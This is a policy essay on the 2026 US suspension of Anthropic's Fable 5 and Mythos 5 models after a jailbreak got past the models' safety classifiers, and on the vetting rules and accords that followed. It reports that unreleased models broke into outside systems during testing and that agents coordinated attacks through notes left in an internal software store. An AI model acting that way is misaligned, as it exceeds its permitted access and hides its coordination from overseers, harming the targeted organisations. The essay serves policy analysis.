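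Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which the director of the NSA would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government would choose together to receive a covered model early.

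The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licences or permits for releasing models, and it gave nobody a right enforceable in court.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. The main one was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for harmful hacking work.

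At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls on both models. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to comply but said the order was probably a misunderstanding.

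### Why the government acted

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter, which Anthropic said gave no specific details of the security concern. Three days later, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything on the public record was secondhand and that much of it came from people with something at stake.

The best-established fact is that researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic confirms that Fable 5 then identified some software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was involved in discussions with the government before the order. Amazon declined to describe the discussions.

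The public heard the government's side mainly from Sacks. He wrote on X that officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, that Amodei had dismissed it as not a serious risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration had then reluctantly imposed the controls. He said the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general use as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks did not issue the order, so his account is also secondhand.

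Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group, how it got in or how the White House knew. Hoefer notes that, according to Anthropic, the government never raised this with the company.

Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. When it tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also tried eight models on the single exploit, and all of them reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who had read an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual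 basis for the order.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its tests, but anyone with access to the same public models could repeat them. The tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little help, though they do not show what else the technique might have drawn out of a model that, by Anthropic's account, finds flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic responds that testers, including the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

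### Approved customers first

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) counted more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The more dangerous model came back before the safer one because the government knew who would be using it.

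OpenAI announced the same day that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 customers the government had approved. It did not name them. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for cyber risk but acknowledged that it might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools. The company agreed to the limit as a temporary step and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

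Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. 9to5Mac reported that Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

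In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could have the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a reprint of the CNBC story). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, adds that the government had to approve the lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The reports and the denial could both be accurate if officials never formally approve anything but companies will not proceed without their informal agreement. By September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, companies wanted a place on the list but did not know who was on it.

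### The framework nobody outside could read

Officials finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and briefed companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from reports and people familiar with the briefing:

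- It covers models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two terms.
- A developer can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form close to the one it will launch.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, where even the developer's own employees have limited access.
- Several officials run the review, not a single agency.

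Three unnamed people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) that the White House framework for vetting AI models exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

CBS News found on 10 September that the framework was still secret and did not require anyone to publish results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model. The administration later refused to release documents on the framework in response to a freedom-of-information suit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

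One defence of the secrecy, made in Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, is that the reviews are meant less to certify safety than to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which a country would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair reason to classify the test questions and results, but not the definition of a covered model, which an adversary could hardly use. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes this objection and adds that secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism, whether officials clear a model or stop it.

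### British testers shut out and readmitted

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, usually before release and always with the developer's consent. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

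Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an unnamed official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

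In October the White House reversed the policy after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites *The Telegraph*. Shutting out the institute for a few weeks did little for security, since it was run by a close ally and had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. The United States had similarly cut Britain off from atomic research in 1946, but that ban lasted 12 years.

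### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name the president now prefers for AI. The companies are Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. They promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

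1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

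The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The accord set no common testing method and appointed no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company could choose its own.

On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" to have its board committee meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (6 December 2026) notes that none of the deadlines requires the auditors to finish their work. The companies also promised to monitor models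 in "critical areas", which nobody had yet fully defined, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

The accord does not settle whether the auditor gets full access or whether anyone outside the company reads the report. Both will matter more than the hiring deadline, which is easy to check.

### Notice and legal power

The government had no trouble getting a say in the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, as it had with private cryptography. Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks on testing the model. They knew what the company was releasing and when, and had far longer to react than the week Bell gave the armed services in 1948. They objected three days after the launch because they had not agreed beforehand on what kind of jailbreak would be serious enough to stop the release.

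The government's legal power to issue the June order was doubtful. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". But Reddie points out that a model such as Fable 5 stays on American servers while users abroad send it questions, so they gain access to its abilities without the technology itself crossing the border. It remains unclear whether existing law covers such access. Mark and Scher had concluded that no agency had a general power to license models, yet the June order had the effect of a licence requirement. Anthropic complied, and the government lifted the order before any court had ruled on it.

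A review shortly before release also misses what models do earlier. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had got into other organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI traced its best-known case, a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, to early May. Nolan reports that agents running an unreleased model struggled with assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. Over time they used it to share partial attacks and divide up the work. Under the framework, officials reportedly ask for models that are nearly ready to launch, so a model could be used internally for months before they saw it. The accord's main advantage over the June order is that it also covers training.

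### What an adversary stood to gain

Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs control. An official can ask whether the model would let an adversary do something that other available tools do not, or can act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, regardless of the alternatives. Anthropic's defence relied on the first approach, as did the 2020 satellite rule, the Corson panel and the wartime test of what 15 scientists could discover in a year. Kimi K2.7 is the most telling example of such an alternative, because the Chinese government did not need an American export to get a Chinese model.

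Hoefer takes the other approach seriously, and the Nene engine is a good reason to do so. Nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and by the time officials can prove that a model is unique, it may be too late. But almost every advanced model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. A government that followed this approach consistently would have to stop nearly all of them, but in June the government stopped only one company's models.

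Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. An independent body should test the scale before officials rely on it, because the companies writing it are the ones that would have to fix the jailbreaks.

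The government can make such estimates. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with the main developers. After the order, CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own experts weakened the case for the control it had imposed. Hoefer complains that no published standard connects such findings to any consequence.

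### Benefits, and what the order cost

No public document shows that officials compared the benefits of Fable 5 with its risks. Anthropic said the order amounted to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people used. For two weeks, the order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to find flaws.

The loss abroad may last longer. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped that Washington would not use such leverage. The European Commission said the order underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Gomez has a commercial interest because Cohere sells an alternative, but the reaction resembles Europe's decision to build Galileo.

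The suspension did have some benefit, because government testers re-examined the safeguards and Anthropic closed the gap that Amazon had found. Whether this required a shutdown depends on whether Sacks was right that Anthropic had refused to act. Anthropic did not directly address that claim in its statement of 12 June.

Waiting is also less useful for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can withdraw it later. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 on the day it received the letter, although it could not take back whatever an attacker had already learned. A developer that releases open weights cannot recall the copies. The case for examining a model before release is therefore strongest for powerful open-weight models, which the August framework reportedly leaves out. The exemption makes some sense while open models trail the best closed ones, and American officials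 could not make a Chinese developer submit its models anyway. It will be harder to defend if an American company releases open weights near the frontier.

### Harm to society

The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 measure only a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computers. The order does not require an estimate of how a model would affect employment, schooling, elections, privacy or its users' mental health. Its one provision on jobs expands the federal government's hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats and models that act outside their instructions, but not the effects of a model that works as intended.

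Those effects are difficult to forecast, as Collingridge warned, and a 30-day review of a single model would be a poor way to measure them because job losses to AI seldom result from one release. But the June order doesn't direct anyone to study them by a better method, such as surveys of employers after deployment or the "social accounts" that the 1966 automation commission wanted.

### The choice of instrument

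Both of Anthropic's partial releases in June have precedents. Mythos 5 went to chosen recipients, like data shared under an atomic access permit. Fable 5 was a version of the same model with some abilities blocked, like the degraded GPS signal. A jailbreak can restore blocked abilities in Fable 5, as differential correction restored accuracy to GPS, but a jailbreak that finds a few minor flaws restores far less than everything Anthropic withheld.

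The government's letter was poorly suited to the problem. A jailbroken model is equally dangerous in the hands of American and foreign criminals, but the letter barred only foreigners. It also barred all of them, including Anthropic's foreign engineers and users in allied countries. The order worked because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans and so shut everyone out. It is easier to understand as pressure on the company to fix the jailbreak, which is roughly how Sacks described it.

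The trusted-partner list fits better, since it limits a dangerous tool to people with a reason to have it. But officials choose the recipients by criteria that outsiders cannot read. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies.

### Review and appeal

Anthropic had no formal way to contest the letter except to go to court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind Commerce's export rules, exempts decisions made under it from the law that lets judges overturn arbitrary agency actions. That leaves mainly constitutional claims, like those Bernstein brought over encryption, which took years. The letter had no reported expiry date, whereas temporary limits on satellite images and even patent secrecy orders lapse unless officials renew them.

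The June order lasted only 18 days, but it ended through negotiation between senior officials and Anthropic, which had the staff and influence to negotiate. A start-up in the same position might have run out of money first. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

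### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union set its rules by statute in the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a "systemic risk", and their developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

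The European definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This list is broader than the American tests but omits employment. Developers need no permission to release a model, and EU courts can review the Commission's decisions. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover the break-ins of 2026.

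Britain's institute has expertise but no power to demand access to a model or stop its release, as events in September showed. It probably learned as much about new models as any other government body outside the United States, but its access depended on the goodwill of two companies and, it turned out, of the US government.

China in effect requires approval for some AI services. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks in five groups, including content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of other people's rights. The company must draw up at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a sample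 of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of questions it should answer.

The Chinese system covers more of a model's everyday effects than the American one, but much of what it screens for is political dissent. It applies to services for the public in mainland China, so it does little to stop a developer from publishing open weights for the rest of the world.

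| System | Duty before release | What it examines | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | None | Cyber abilities | Nobody under the order; Commerce used export controls |
| White House accord | None in law | The company's own controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended actions | The company |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and notification for the largest models, but no licence | Serious risks to health, safety, rights and society | The Commission |
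| Britain's institute | None | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Nobody |
| China's filing rules | Security assessment and filing | Political content, discrimination, rights and accuracy | The internet regulator |

### The rival proposals

In June Anthropic objected to the procedure, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei outlined such a law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

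The best argument for this plan is that it covers models before release, when the break-ins of 2026 happened, and would give a company like Anthropic a rule to rely on and a decision it could appeal. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would write rules that only they could afford to meet. Exempting smaller developers would partly answer that objection, but not the suspicion that Anthropic would help define what counts as risky.

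OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework* on the day Trump signed the June order. In it, the company argues that democratic processes should settle such choices, and that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. According to Khan (2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), the blueprint would also write recent state laws into federal law, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

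On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The strength of this idea is that nobody has to foresee each harm, because developers stop at measurable points to check their safeguards. This is close to the small, correctable steps that Collingridge recommended. But it needs a good measure of AI ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

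Trahan wants oversight to move to a civilian agency and is a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would remove it from the security agencies. The NSA director now decides which models are covered. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has a use for the abilities it is judging. A civilian agency would have less reason to keep its criteria secret, but would still need the NSA's knowledge of what adversaries can do.

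Opponents of licensing distrust all of these bodies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors and said it was likely to prove more arbitrary than President Biden's policy. The opponents' strongest evidence is the June order, in which officials stopped a widely used product over an ability that a free Chinese model also had. A permanent licensing office would face the same pressure as the FDA to delay too much.

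But the June shutdown happened in a country without a licensing law, ten days after the president had disclaimed one. Opponents therefore need to limit export-control letters as well as licences. The simplest way is a statute that sets out when the government may stop a release, for how long, and who can overrule it.
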